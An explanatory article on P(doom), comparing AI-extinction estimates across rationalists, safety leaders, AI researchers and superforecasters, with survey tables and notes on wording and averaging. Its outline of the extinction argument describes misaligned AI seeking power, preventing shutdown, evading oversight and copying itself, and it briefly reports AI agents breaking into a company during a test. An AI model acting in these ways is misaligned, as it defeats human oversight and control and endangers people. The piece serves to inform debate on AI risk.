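# Why rationalist-community forecasters differ from the median view on AI extinction, and how sceptics have argued for a lower risk

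## What is being estimated, and by whom?

Researchers, company executives, bloggers and forecasters have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. This estimate is called P(doom), after the notation for the probability of an event. Published values range from well under 1% to over 95%. Many of the high ones come from the rationalist and effective-altruist communities, two overlapping movements that took up the danger early. Forecasters with a strong record on other questions tend to give much lower estimates. Part of that gap may not reflect real disagreement, since two people who both say 10% can have different events in mind.

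The phrase "p(doom)" seems to have started on LessWrong, the rationalists' main website. The earliest known use is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, who wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He meant the end of the world from any cause, and he suspected that frightening people was good marketing. Rationalists and AI researchers later used the phrase among themselves as shorthand for the risk from AI. Crouse (2025), in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, recalls that people once considered it a dark joke.

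By the end of 2023, newspapers were explaining P(doom) to their readers. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, had left Google in May and begun warning about the technology he had helped to build. P(doom) estimates reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), backed him publicly and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that week that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds.

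### The people giving the numbers

The rationalist community formed around a few blogs. The main ones were LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex, which Astral Codex Ten succeeded in 2021. Members try to reason well under uncertainty. They attach a credence (a personal probability) to many kinds of claims and try to revise it as evidence comes in, so asking one of them for a P(doom) is less odd than it would be elsewhere. Membership is loosely defined. Many people read the blogs and never meet another rationalist, and 5,975 readers, members or not, filled in the questionnaire behind Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025).

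Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. They overlap heavily with the rationalists. Of the LessWrong readers who answered a question about it in 2023, 28% called themselves effective altruists and another 35% chose "sorta". But AI risk is one cause among several for effective altruists. Global health and poverty dominated the movement's early surveys, and at least half of the respondents to its 2024 survey wanted significant resources or more for every major cause, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which reports a separate 2024 survey, found that active effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They also rated AI risk as less promising than some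 other causes. Claims about what effective altruists think about AI therefore often describe the views of the AI-focused part of the movement.

AI safety researchers work full-time on preventing harm from advanced AI, through technical work or policy. Many came from the two communities above, but they also have their own factions. One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) listed several, among them clusters around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation), the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning and Anthropic. Another commenter guessed that the cluster at the meeting where the survey was taken represented about 30% of the thinking in the field.

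Estimates also come from AI researchers at large. In 2023, 2,778 of them answered a long questionnaire. The organisers had chosen them because they had published in leading AI venues, regardless of whether they worried about extinction.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the name "superforecasters" to generalists who did unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The questions covered topics such as elections, wars and prices, and resolved within months or a few years. Superforecasters may know little about AI. Some rationalists forecast as a hobby, and about 16% of LessWrong readers in 2023 counted themselves part of the forecasting community, but this doesn't show how accurate their forecasts are.

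Last comes the public, much of which met the whole question in September 2026.

"The median view" is therefore ambiguous, because a median depends on whose answers are counted. For roughly the same outcome, the median estimate was 25% among AI safety leaders in 2026 and 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The median among superforecasters is lower still. A rationalist who estimates 20% is below the first of these medians and far above the others, so anyone who calls that rationalist an outlier should specify the population.

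### What counts as doom, by when, and on what condition

Extinction is the narrowest outcome. It means that every human dies, though a study may set a threshold below which a few survivors still count as extinction. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Disempowerment means that people live on but no longer decide what happens to them or to the world. Most writers treat it as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent.

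The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Of those who answered, 59 allowed their answers to be published. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%, saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment so long as human preferences, after reflection, kept a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans around. Both answered the same question, but it is not clear that their estimates should be averaged together.

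Some surveys cover even broader outcomes. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, 44 AI safety researchers estimated the probability that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been. That includes a future in which people live comfortably but humanity never achieves most of its potential. Forecasting studies, by contrast, often estimate the risk of a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Humanity could survive such a catastrophe, which would kill over 800 million people at today's population.

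A person's P(doom) can depend heavily on which outcome counts as doom. In the discussion of the Summit results, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave about 35% for an AI takeover within ten years and said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt guesses that, given a takeover, literal extinction is around 25% likely over the next 300 years, and that about half of the people then alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives roughly 9% for a takeover that leads to extinction. A list of P(doom) figures could therefore fairly show Shlegeris at 35% or at 9%, depending on whether doom meant takeover or extinction.

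Compilers of these estimates sometimes confuse AI takeover with human extinction. Axios reported that Hinton estimates a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. In the remark that TechSpot quoted, he gave the same range for the chance "that these things will take over", and called it a wild guess.

The estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's figure is for the next decade, the Summit question ran to 2100, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were asked about the next hundred years. A constant 10% chance per decade would compound to a little over 50% by 2100, but the risk need not stay constant. Someone who expects all the danger to arrive with the first superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than people at almost everything), and to pass if those turn out safe, might give nearly the same number for 2060 as for 2100.

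Then there is the condition. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. That is a conditional claim, and Christiano could hold it while thinking it fairly unlikely that anyone will do such a thing soon. To get an unconditional probability, one multiplies the conditional one by the chance that the condition comes true:

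P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI is built) × P(catastrophe | advanced AI is built)

The bar means "given that", and the formula leaves out catastrophes that do not need advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, used roughly this method to reach his 20% estimate in July 2023. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Someone who fully agreed with him about the danger but saw only a 10% chance of human-level AI in that decade would have ended near 5%. Disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive can therefore look like disagreement about how dangerous it is.

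### Own impressions and adjusted views

Hinton has given two estimates of the existential threat from AI. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said he actually put it at more than 50%. He explained that he does not usually give that figure because other people think the risk is smaller, and he arrives at 10 to 20% once he takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes the higher figure.

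Rationalists call the higher of Hinton's figures an independent impression, meaning the estimate a person reaches from the evidence and arguments while setting aside other people's conclusions. The lower is an all-things-considered view, which also treats the disagreement of informed people as evidence. If someone reaches 50% alone and then gives equal weight to three colleagues who each say 5%, the plain average is about 16%. If the colleagues each said 90%, it would be 80%. There are better ways to combine probabilities than a plain average, but they would all move the estimate towards the colleagues' figures too.

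The adjusted figure is probably the better guide for deciding what to do. But it makes it harder to find out what a field believes, because averaging such answers counts the same opinions several times, and the spread looks smaller than it is. Lists of P(doom) figures mix the two kinds without distinguishing them. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a thread in which people guessed the results of the 44-person survey before seeing them, contains an exception. One participant gave about 4% as a personal answer to a question on that survey and marked it as an all-things-considered belief. The same person had earlier put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 10%, conditional on someone building transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). Without the labels, those two numbers would look like a change of mind.

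### The basic argument for extinction

Many of the people with high figures rely on some version of one argument, which Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to develop. In outline it goes like this:

1. People build AI systems that outperform humans at most of the things that bring power in the world, and that pursue goals over long periods without instructions for every step.
2. Some of those systems are misaligned: they have goals that their makers did not intend. Developers do not write goals into a modern AI system line by line. They train it on examples and rewards, and a system that behaved well throughout its training may have picked up some other goal along the way.
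3. A misaligned system seeks power, because power is useful for almost any goal. The means, as AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence* has them, include acquiring resources, self-improvement and preventing shutdown.
4. People fail to stop it. In the scenarios that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sets out, the system evades oversight and copies itself, or AI has been improving AI faster than anyone could follow.
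5. The loss of control is permanent, since a system that was capable enough to take control is also capable enough to keep it.
6. Humans die out. The system may kill them because they could still interfere with its plans, or it may simply put the land and energy they depend on to some other use.

None of these steps requires the system to hate anyone. Steps 1 to 5 already amount to permanent disempowerment, so a person can accept all of them and still give extinction a low probability. Greenblatt's 25% is an estimate of the probability of step 6, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has assigned a probability to each step in a similar sequence and multiplied them together.

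The argument concerns AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, not people who deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon. Only some P(doom) figures include such misuse. Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, told AI Impacts in an interview that he thought only around half of the existential risk from AI came from misalignment.

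## How far apart are the estimates?

The medians of two surveys from the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of about ten. In February, the median attendee at the Summit on Existential Security gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. In May and June, the median superforecaster on a standing panel gave a 2.4% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by the same date. The two figures are for different outcomes, so the gap doesn't measure disagreement about a single event. Most of the medians that researchers and forecasting groups have collected since 2021 lie between these two.

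The standing panel is called LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. The "AI experts" who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also answered.

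The same institute held a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022, in which superforecasters made forecasts alongside subject experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Samotsvety is a much smaller team of forecasters with strong records in online contests.

The main results, newest first:

| Group | Date | Number | Outcome | Horizon | Median | Other figures |
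|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models | Sept 2026 | 4 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12.3% | – |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | – | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 5% | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | – | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.4% | – |
| Summit attendees | Feb 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | Mean 34%; quartiles 14% and 50% |
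| AI researchers | Dec 2024 | – | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | – | 10% | Quartiles 1% and 25% |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% | – |
| 2022 tournament | June–Oct 2022 | 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | Public: 2% |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | 13 | Takeover by misaligned AI, if no other catastrophe comes first | 2100 | 25% (group estimate) | – |
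| AI risk researchers | May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | None | 30% | Mean about 40% |
| AI risk researchers | May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse for lack of technical safety research | None | 20% | Mean about 30% |

### What the 2026 panel expects

The LEAP experts' forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports wave 9 of the panel, gives their forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. The figures were 1% and 5% for 2050, and 2% and 10% for 2100.

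The panel also gave estimates with no assumption about speed. The median expert estimate was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Superforecasters' medians were lower, at 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%, according to insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article from September 2026.

Suppose one person held all three of the experts' figures for 2100 and thought that progress must be either slow or rapid. That person would be giving the rapid world a probability of 3/8:

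(3/8 × 10%) + (5/8 × 2%) = 5%

There may be no expert who thinks this, because medians don't combine the way one person's probabilities do. But it roughly shows how much expectations about the speed of progress can matter. A person with the same view of the danger who was sure of rapid progress would say 10% instead of 5%.

That is still well short of the Summit's 25%. Summit attendees expect fast progress. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. But attendees who expected AI sooner had only a weak tendency to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between date and risk estimate was −0.25, so a linear fit would explain about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Expected speed probably explains part of the gap between the Summit and the panel, but much less of the disagreement within the Summit.

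Despite their low figures, superforecasters don't think AI is harmless. The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62%, and the public at 35%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. For a disaster that kills hundreds of millions, by contrast, the superforecasters' figure was about half the experts'.

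In their written reasons, some panellists argued that smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protections before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Others were less hopeful, though optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. The possible causes they described included engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, an AI-driven nuclear escalation and an AI that nobody could control. One of the more optimistic respondents thought that deaths on this scale would probably still involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. The LEAP figures therefore cover a good deal besides AI takeover, and a panellist could give 5% while thinking that misaligned AI accounts for only a small part of it.

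The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid world and roughly 30% in the slow world.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to four AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median answer of 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These are two to three times the experts' figures. The models' answers also differed from each other, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and Astra 7.5%.

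The institute argues that these forecasts should be taken seriously because, by July, one AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. That is some evidence, but nobody can score accuracy on catastrophes, for models or for people. The models also learned from text that includes years of argument about P(doom), so their forecasts are not really independent of it. The human panel had finished in June, but the models answered after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, so that news could explain part of the difference.

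### Which figures can be compared?

The most direct comparison is between experts and superforecasters in LEAP, who answered the same question at the same time. The experts' median estimate for 2100 is about twice the superforecasters'.

The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2.1% in the 2022 tournament and 2.4% on the 2026 panel. The two groups may have had different members, and the questions may not have been worded identically. Even so, a rise of 0.3 percentage points is small for a period that began months before ChatGPT's release and ended with AI systems doing much of their makers' programming.

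The AI researchers' median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. Hanania quotes the later result, for "extinction or extreme disempowerment", in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. The rise may reflect growing worry in the field, but a small change in wording or in who replied could also move a median from one round number to the next.

Summit attendees' estimates can be compared with AI researchers', with some care, because both cover extinction together with lasting disempowerment. But the Summit question covered every cause, not only AI, and at least one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from effects such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. AI probably accounts for a large share of the 25%, given who attended, but the survey didn't measure that share separately.

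The Summit and LEAP estimates are harder to compare, because the Summit estimates include permanent disempowerment, which might not kill many people, while a catastrophe as LEAP defines it might not be permanent. A fast extinction would count as a catastrophe under that definition, so anyone who gives AI catastrophe a 2.4% chance must give fast extinction by AI no more than 2.4%, and most would presumably give it less. The gap between superforecasters and Summit attendees on extinction alone might be larger or smaller than tenfold, depending on how much of each attendee's estimate was for disempowerment, which the survey didn't measure.

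Some figures that circulate alongside these aren't comparable with them. In late 2025, researchers at MIT had 272 experts from 37 countries rate 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The LEAP experts' figure for the same year was 0.3%, but the two studies define catastrophe so differently that a person could easily hold both views. LEAP's threshold is over 800 million deaths. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a catastrophe in the MIT study meant over one million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

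News reports add to the confusion by quoting different groups from the 2022 tournament. IDM's article puts the risk of extinction from AI near 3%, which is the AI experts' median, while the Irish Times gives the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

### Older surveys of the concerned and of the public

The 2021 figures come from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The recipients were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy (a funder linked to effective altruism) and two university research centres, or had recently left OpenAI. The 44 replies, reported in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, ranged from about 2% to 98%. The person near 2% still put the chance that people achieve human-level AI at about 94%. Another respondent answered 98% and 96% to the two questions and expected the people deploying AI not to care much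 whether it was safe.

Bensinger had expected his colleagues to be more worried than the survey found. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to his survey's question about technical research. In the survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did so. He attributed the difference at least partly to changes in the field since 2017, but said that the result also cast some doubt on his original claim and that he should have hedged more when repeating it. MIRI staff were only slightly over-represented, making up about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer.

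Samotsvety's estimate suggests that a good forecasting record does not by itself lead to a low P(doom). Its 13 forecasters, a few of them also superforecasters, gave misaligned AI a 25% chance of taking over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came before AI capable of it. But the group had recruited some members through social connections, which by its own account made it somewhat more effective-altruist than it would otherwise have been, and most members had at least read Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step report on AI risk. Thirteen people are too few to separate the effects of familiarity with the argument, sympathy with the community and accuracy on other questions. The Irish Times mentions another small group from 2023, nine "expert forecasters" who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, a date a century later than in most of the other surveys.

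LessWrong's 2023 reader survey doesn't provide a clear estimate of AI risk from ordinary rationalists. On an item labelled "Global Catastrophic Risk", 493 readers gave a median answer of 65%, with quartiles of 30% and 80%. But the label doesn't mention AI, and the results don't include the question's wording, so it's unclear whether 65% is the chance of a catastrophe or the chance of avoiding one. The high figures that people quote for "rationalists" mostly come from researchers and leaders who work on AI risk. Ordinary readers of the blogs might be less worried, or just as worried.

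The public's answers are the hardest to interpret because they vary a great deal with the wording of the question. In the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, close to the AI experts' median. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely nine threats were to end the human race, without asking for percentages or setting a date. AI ranked seventh, with 44% calling it somewhat or very likely to do so, well behind nuclear war at 70%. In another 2023 survey, 66% thought AI was not at all likely to cause extinction within ten years.

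### Disagreement inside each group

Estimates can differ far more within a group than between the medians of two groups. In the 2022 tournament, everyone answered the same question about extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, a difference of a factor of about eight. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero.

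Among all the superforecasters and experts, excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile estimate was below one in a million and the 95th was 37%. On this measure, knowing that someone is a superforecaster is not much help in predicting their estimate.

But orders of magnitude overstate the differences between very small estimates. One in a million and one in ten billion are four orders of magnitude apart, yet hardly anyone would act differently because of that gap, while going from 3% to 30% is only one order of magnitude and would change most people's plans. On an ordinary percentage scale, the superforecasters cluster near the bottom, since half of them said 0.38% or less. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts are spread fairly evenly, in orders of magnitude, from one in a thousand to near-certainty. So the groups differ in a way that matters, even though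 each includes people whose estimates would fit better in the other.

The tournament also had 15 specialists in existential risk generally, who agreed with each other more than the AI experts did. The specialists' answers for 2100 varied by one or two orders of magnitude. For 2030, even the specialists disagreed widely, and the AI experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude. A likely reason is that a forecast for 2030 depends on whether a sufficiently dangerous AI could exist by then, whereas most people accept that one might exist by 2100.

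The ratio between the groups' estimates also shrinks for later dates. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 36 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. The 2026 panel estimated the chance of a tenth of humanity dying, and the ratio was three for 2030 and a little over two for the later dates. The panel's experts are a broader mix of people, and this outcome is more likely than extinction, so the smaller ratios needn't mean that the two sides have moved closer.

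AI researchers' estimates in December 2024 and Summit attendees' estimates in 2026 differ more at the low end than at the high end. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, while the lowest answer among the 59 attendees was 5%, which was the AI researchers' median in 2023. Few people who think the risk is 1% would make a career of preventing it, so the lack of low answers at such a meeting is to be expected. At the high end, a quarter of the researchers said 25% or more, so the median attendee's estimate would not be unusual at a machine-learning conference.

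Summit attendees were more divided at the high end. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but nine attendees gave 70% or more, and the highest answer was 95%. Those nine answers help pull the mean up to 34%, well above the median. Quoting the mean as the typical view of AI safety leaders therefore gives extra weight to the most worried attendees.

### What named people have said

One of the lowest published estimates from an individual comes from David Thorstad, a sceptical philosopher. When pressed for a number in 2021, he put the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Readers on LessWrong were incredulous, but his figure would not have been among the lowest tenth of superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament.

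Other sceptics won't give a number. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has said only that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called extinction "pretty unlikely" but thought an AI-caused disaster on the scale of Covid was fairly likely. Any average of published P(doom) figures is therefore too high, or at least incomplete, because people who think the question is silly tend not to answer it.

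Some effective altruists also give low estimates. In *ai might kill everyone*, one member put the risk at "maybe 1 or 2%" and added that this often made the writer "outrageously optimistic" among effective altruists. Outside those circles, the same estimate would be unusually alarming. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, has described the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an example. Most of the survey medians would fall within that range.

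In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Harford quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, one of the few from a prominent researcher that states both an outcome and a date. The Irish Times attributes a chance of more than 10% by 2030 to an Anthropic "whistleblower". This could be a second person's forecast, which would be considerably more alarming than Hubinger's, or a garbled version of his with the time cut by more than half.

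Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a P(doom) of 25%, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35%, but he thinks a takeover would often leave survivors. Liron Shapira, who runs AI Doom Debates, calls himself a doomer and puts the chance of disaster from advanced AI at roughly 50%. Yudkowsky gives a higher estimate than any of them and regards extinction as close to certain if people build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

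Scott Alexander published a list of such estimates in 2023, mostly from people who were worried about AI. The median, excluding the surveys on the list, was around 25%, the same as at the Summit three years later. Both samples come from the same circles, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimated how long after AGI the world would reach a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gave a 25% chance that this would take less than 3 years, 50% less than 10 and 75% less than 50. He called this estimate a hand-wavey attempt to combine some of his other numbers.

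Adding the two medians gives a date of about 2044. The proper median would be somewhat later, because the slow cases in both of Alexander's estimates extend much further than the fast ones. He thinks it quite likely that some AI will be able to eliminate humanity within the lifetimes of most people now alive. This isn't a P(doom), because his definition covers whether an AI could eliminate humanity if it wanted to, but not how likely it is to want to. A sceptic could therefore accept his whole timetable and still put the risk of extinction below 1%.

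## What do the numbers measure, and can they be justified?

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the organisers surveyed members of the public about human extinction, asking the question in more than one way. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in odds, with a different set of example probabilities to guide them, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Nothing suggests that the second group knew more about the subject.

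A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement saw this as strong evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one already has in mind. Someone who has to give a percentage thinks of numbers from 1 to 99, so 1% can seem the natural way to express "possible, but very unlikely". Odds bring lotteries to mind, where one in several million is normal. But the odds version also gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison, and these could also explain the drop. Another commenter suggested testing this by pairing percentages with rare examples, such as death by lightning, and odds with common ones, such as a coin landing tails.

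The organisers had tried this only on the public. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. The first commenter agreed but said that a much weaker effect could still be enormous. If the odds format lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the AI experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, putting the experts slightly below the superforecasters. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but the public's answers are a good reason to test the format on both groups.

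### Small changes of wording

AI researchers' answers also depend on the wording, though far less. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Respondents were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause it, how likely those advances were to cause it within 100 years, or how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents answered above 10%, depending on the version.

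A consistent person can't think AI is more likely to cause extinction through loss of control, or within the next hundred years, than to cause it in any way at any time. But each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody had to compare their answers to different versions.

*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that the 2022 survey included two such questions, with median answers of 5% and 10%. That difference is as large as the apparent rise in AI researchers' estimates between 2023 and December 2024, so wording alone could explain the rise.

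Some researchers objected to how the questions were framed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that could outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher expects.

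This complaint is fair for some of the survey's figures but not others. In the 2022 version of one question, respondents had to assume that such machines would exist and then divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers are therefore conditional on such machines existing. The three extinction questions from 2023 don't include that assumption, so respondents who doubted that anyone would build such machines could give a lower answer.

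Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill people or what it would be capable of. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. Dietterich doubted that many respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and the organisers didn't ask them to back up their predictions. I think both sides can be right, because the survey can be good evidence that worry is common among AI researchers without being good evidence that the worry is correct.

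One of LEAP's questions had a different problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, but the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A forecast of how other people will vote can differ a lot from the forecaster's own probability. Take a panellist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is:

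(0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 26%

Her actual probability is 20%, but the institute scores this question by squared error, which makes 26% her best answer. If it scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, the share she considers most likely.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected its report. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, so some of the answers may be probabilities of rapid progress while others are predicted vote shares. The institute's design was reasonable, because the panel's votes can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed. But the design means that the 23% can't be used as the weight on rapid progress when combining the panel's separate catastrophe forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios.

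### The superforecasters' 0.15%

People sometimes quote 0.15% by 2100 as the superforecasters' P(doom). The figure comes from a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters, mainly about whether AI could greatly speed up its own development. For the risk by 2100, they asked only for an intuitive impression rather than a detailed forecast, and the figure is labelled that way in a footnote. Superforecasters earned their reputation by researching questions and revising their answers, so their quick impressions deserve less trust than their usual forecasts.

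The sample is also tiny. The median of ten answers is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth highest, so one or two different participants could have changed it considerably. METR warns that some of the study's aggregates are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

Still, the 0.15% is consistent with the same superforecasters' other answers. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of Covid and a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, while the experts' were above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume that AI progress would become three or even ten times faster, but the gap remained. Although the second decimal place of the 0.15% is unreliable, the superforecasters in this study did expect far less upheaval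 than the experts.

### What an average hides

Suppose five forecasters put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Their mean is 23.2% and their median is 5%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0654

Turning 0.0654 back into a probability gives 0.0654/1.0654, or about 6.1%. So the same five people can have a collective P(doom) of 5%, 6% or 23%. The three summaries also react very differently when a single forecaster, or a pair, changes position:

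| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 99.9% | 25.2% | 5% | 14.4% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 3.8% | 5% | 1.9% |

The mean mostly reflects the highest answer. Without the person at 90%, it would be 6.5%. It barely changes if the lowest answer is one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme confidence in either direction, and a single answer of exactly zero makes it zero. It would therefore be zero for the 2022 tournament, where seven people gave that answer. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. It stays at 5% whether the two most worried forecasters say 6% and 7% or 20% and 90%.

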